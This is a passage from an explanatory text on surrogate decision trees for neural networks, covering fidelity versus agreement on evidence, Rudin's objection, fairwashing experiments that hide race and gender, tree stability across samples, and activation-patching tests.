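A similar gap appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. These models were trained on Java functions, and simplifying one part at a time changed more of their predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from simplifying a component that helps copy words from earlier in the function. With that component reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement with the original model on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But there was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java code, or in one of two tests on translating instructions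 into commands. It is hard to predict which new inputs will break a simplification.

TreeView and cluster paths also derive their groups from a fixed set of inputs and assign every later input to one of those groups. An input unlike any in that set still gets a label, and the label doesn't indicate that the fit is poor. A developer could record how far each input's activations lie from the nearest centre and be wary of the explanation when the distance is unusually large. Measuring fidelity on deliberately unfamiliar inputs would test more directly whether the tree still matches the network on them.

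### Agreement on answers and agreement on evidence

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured whether a surrogate gives the same answers as the model it stands for separately from whether it does so for the same reasons. Their surrogates are openly available language models that researchers study in place of models they can reach only through an interface. These surrogates are not trees and were not fitted to the models they stand for, so the results apply to surrogate trees only by analogy, but the same method of measurement can be used on trees.

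In the main test, Chlenski and colleagues asked eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and used the shift in this preference to measure how much the answer depended on that sentence. For the models with accessible internals, they also compared the activity inside.

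| What two models have in common | Median $r^2$ between models |
|---|---|
| Strength of preference for "yes" | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of deleting single words | 0.17 |
| Parts of the text that receive attention | 0.90 |
| Whether a deletion moves the activations towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 |

The models agreed much more on answers than on the evidence for them. They agreed most on attention, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's response to deletions (a median $r^2$ of 0.002). Similar internal patterns therefore did little to show that two models used the text the same way.

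Part of the gap between answers and evidence comes from pooling the questions. Any two competent models lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no, which alone produces a high correlation between their preferences. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the correlations were 0.50 for preferences and 0.43 for sentence deletions, and among the "no" questions they were 0.41 and 0.43. When both models answered correctly, the correlation was higher for deletions than for preferences. The study therefore makes a good case for measuring agreement on answers and reasons separately, but it doesn't establish that models always agree less on reasons. The same deletion test would work on a tree and a network, with the analyst changing one variable at a time and checking whether both outputs respond.

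### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. A reader who sees the explanation of a single prediction can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

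The first half of the argument assumes that a perfect copy would be readable, but RENTT's perfect copy is a tree with 7.6 million nodes, which is too large to read. The second half is harder to answer.

One reply is to state the error rate for each leaf and withhold the weakest leaves, as *ReasonX* does.

For a single case, the reader can often check the tree's answer directly instead of relying on an error rate. The bank has already run the network on the application, so its answer can easily be compared with the tree's, and if they differ, the explanation is wrong. Rudin's objection has more force when the answers match. If the network refused the applicant because of a postcode and the tree also predicts a refusal, but for a different reason, the reader can't tell from the leaf's fidelity or the matching answer that the tree's reason is wrong.

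Sometimes there are clues about where a surrogate's reasons will match those of the model it explains. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate to explain GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence gave especially strong support to the answer, Qwen picked out the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other cases. A simple comparison of shared words reached 63% on the strong cases, so Qwen's advantage was real but limited. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases where its reasons matched GPT-4o's.

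Another response is to use the tree to find things to check instead of treating it as a finished explanation, as happened when a physician read Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. A wrong rule then wastes some time but doesn't mislead an applicant. Discoveries about the world also need to be checked against real outcomes.

None of these replies helps someone who is entitled to the actual reason for a decision. In that case, Rudin's advice to use a readable model is sound whenever such a model predicts about as well as the network.

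### Explanations that leave out a sensitive variable

A misleading tree can be accidental or deliberate. Lakkaraju and Bastani built one deliberately as an experiment, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which of 37 variables a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Race and gender were the clearest exclusions. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

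The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two variables the students wanted. They generated three explanations of it with a modified version of MUSE that could ban some variables and favor others. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

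| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | included | absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | absent | absent | 70% |
| Second explanation | 98.9% | included | included | 10% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | absent | included | 88% |

The students trusted the explanation with the highest fidelity least of the three, and their comments confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender. Telling them in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations and not causes evidently didn't help. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance.

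Lakkaraju and Bastani also derived a condition under which such explanations exist. Write $d(a,b)$ for the share of inputs on which models $a$ and $b$ disagree. Let $f$ be the black box, $g$ its best readable explanation, and $f_+$ the closest model to $f$ that uses only acceptable variables. If $g_+$ is the best acceptable explanation of $f_+$, then

$$d(g_+, f) \;\le\; d(g,f) + 2\,d(f_+,f) + \epsilon_A ,$$

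where $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by explaining $f_+$ with acceptable variables only. The bound follows from the fact that disagreements along a chain of models can at most add up. The term $d(f_+,f)$ is small when other variables, such as postcode, can stand in for race. If the three quantities are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, an explanation that never mentions race has a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

A surrogate can hide unequal results as well as forbidden variables, a practice that researchers call fairwashing. Suppose a network judges 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom belong to a minority, and approves 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority. A surrogate that changes 20 of the minority's refusals to approvals and copies every other decision has a fidelity of 98%, but it approves 70% of both groups. If the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of the inputs, a surrogate with fidelity $F$ can change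 the gap in approval rates by up to $(1-F)/s$, which here is 0.02/0.1, or 20 percentage points. Fidelity within the minority is only 80%, so reporting fidelity for each group would reveal the mismatch.

An auditor who can query the model can change only a forbidden variable, such as race, in each record and run the model again to see how many decisions depend on it directly. Six more students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study could do something similar by asking for explanations organised by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

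### A new sample can produce a different tree

Even an honest analyst may get a different tree from a new sample of inputs, because the sample can reverse the order of two nearly tied splits. The two trees may have almost the same fidelity.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) found that trees with about the same fidelity can differ in how consistent their structure is from one fitting to the next. They trained a random forest on 1,000 artificial records with five variables, then fitted a tree to the same forest 100 times, using new artificial inputs each time. Their algorithm drew inputs at each node until another sample was likely enough to lead to the same split, or until it reached a limit. With limits of 10,000, 100,000 and a million inputs per node, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases, but all 100 trees had the same structure only with the highest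 limit.

The required sample size depends on how close the competitors are. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole trees instead of single splits. Suppose the best tree beats a rival by an average loss of $d$, and the difference between their losses varies from input to input with variance $\sigma^2$. For the chance that a new sample would reverse the order to stay below 5%, the sample needs

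$$n > \frac{2\,z^2\sigma^2}{d^2}, \qquad z = 1.645 .$$

The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both the current sample and the new one. If there are several rivals, the method adds up their chances of winning and keeps the total below 5%.

If two trees have fidelities of 95% and 94.5%, and on 4% of inputs exactly one of them matches the network, then $d$ is 0.005, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.04, and the formula gives roughly 8,700 inputs. If the fidelities differ by only 0.05 percentage points, it gives about 866,000. Such a small difference is irrelevant for prediction, but it can determine which variable appears at the top of the tree used as an explanation.

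Zhou, Xu and Hooker tried their method on two medical datasets, again with a random forest as the black box and 100 repetitions. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same variable at every node, even if the thresholds differed.

| Data | Commonest tree with 1,000 inputs | Commonest tree with up to 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Breast cell measurements | 11% of runs | 94% of runs |

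With 1,000 inputs, at least 64% of the mammogram trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27% split first on whether it had a clear margin. Two doctors could therefore have received different explanations of the same forest. The trees for the cell data were even less stable, probably because the main variables include a nucleus's radius, perimeter and area, which are almost interchangeable. These trees had a depth of three. At a depth of seven, the method no longer made the cell-data trees more stable, because too many of them were nearly tied.

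Fidelity doesn't always predict stability for other surrogates either. *φ-Table* (2025) reports both for linear surrogates over 20 repetitions per dataset. Fidelity was only moderate for data on aircraft noise, concrete strength and Californian house prices. The coefficients hardly changed between samples for the first two, but those for house prices were the least stable of all.

A tree that is supposed to explain the black box has to be reproducible, but one that replaces it does not. If the tree makes the decisions, it is the true reason for them, even if chance helped to choose its splits. *Approximation Trees* gives the example of a depression questionnaire with 88 questions. The most common tree, which appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions, required at most five answers and agreed with the full model about 90% of the time. A clinic could adopt that tree even though the other 14 repetitions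 produced different ones.

A reproducible tree can still give the wrong explanation. If postcodes are missing from the data, every refit will use income instead. Both methods also keep the black box fixed, so they don't measure how much the tree would change if the developer retrained the black box on new records.

### Changing the activations

Outputs can't settle which reasons a network uses, and neither can a tree fitted to clusters in its hidden layers. Two groups of neurons may carry nearly the same information, and the tree may test one group while the later layers use only the other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn about closely related mistakes. A simplified version of a network can reproduce its activations through a different computation, and a feature that makes sense to people may play no part in the output.

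The same caution applies to Boix-Adserà's linear probes. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the later layers might not use it.

To find out what the later layers use, someone has to change the activations and see whether the output moves as the tree predicts. Researchers call copying activations from one run of a network into another activation patching. For a TreeView tree, the test could run as follows:

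1. Choose two inputs and record their hidden activations and cluster labels.
2. Pick one factor and replace its activations in the first input with those from the second.
3. Run the remaining layers on the mixed activations and record the class.
4. Swap the same factor's label in the first input's meta-feature and record the tree's class.
5. Repeat for many pairs and count the matches.

If the inputs have activations $y$ and $y'$ and meta-features $m$ and $m'$, and $i \leftarrow$ marks the factor that comes from the second input, the score is

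$$F_{\text{swap}} = \Pr\big[\,T_{YZ}(y_{\,i \leftarrow y'}) = \tau(m_{\,i \leftarrow m'})\,\big].$$

The eight loan applications from the TreeView example illustrate the test. Application E has activations of 1.8, 2.3, 0 and 0, and both the network and the tree approve it. Replacing its second factor with that of application G gives 1.8, 2.3, 2.4 and 1.8. The tree now predicts "review", and it passes the test if the network's last layer also predicts "review".

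A swap within one group can also reveal a difference that affects the network's output. Applications A and C have identical labels, so the tree predicts that giving A the first factor of C will change nothing. But the mixed activations are identical to C's, and the network's output changes from "refuse" to "review". Ordinary fidelity doesn't detect this difference. It counts A as a success because both models output "refuse" for it.

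A tree with one leaf never predicts a change, so it will score well if most swaps leave the network's answer unchanged, just as it scores well on ordinary fidelity when the classes are unbalanced. The analyst should therefore report one score for the swaps where the tree predicts a change and another for the swaps where the network's answer changes.

Hada and colleagues came closest to this test with their sparse oblique trees. They switched activations on and off and found that the network's output usually changed to the class the tree predicted. Friedman and colleagues replaced activations with cluster centres in a running model, which tests whether the clusters keep the information the network uses, but they had no tree whose predictions they could check. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method that they cite, is closer to the swap within a group, since it exchanges activations that a hypothesis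 treats as equivalent and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a TreeView tree or on cluster paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler changed the colours in their images but did not change the activations directly.

The test also has weaknesses. The mixed activations for E and G match those of an applicant with an income of 48 and a debt of 13, but in a deep network, mixed activations may be unlike any that a real input produces, so the network's response to them may not be typical. A network can also have a second way of reaching the same answer, so changing a factor it normally uses may have no effect.

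More than one explanation can pass the test. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned group operations, a generalisation of addition. One team worked out an algorithm for them in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete in 2025. All three teams had full access to the networks. An auditor who can only query a model can't run the test and has to rely on changing the model's inputs.
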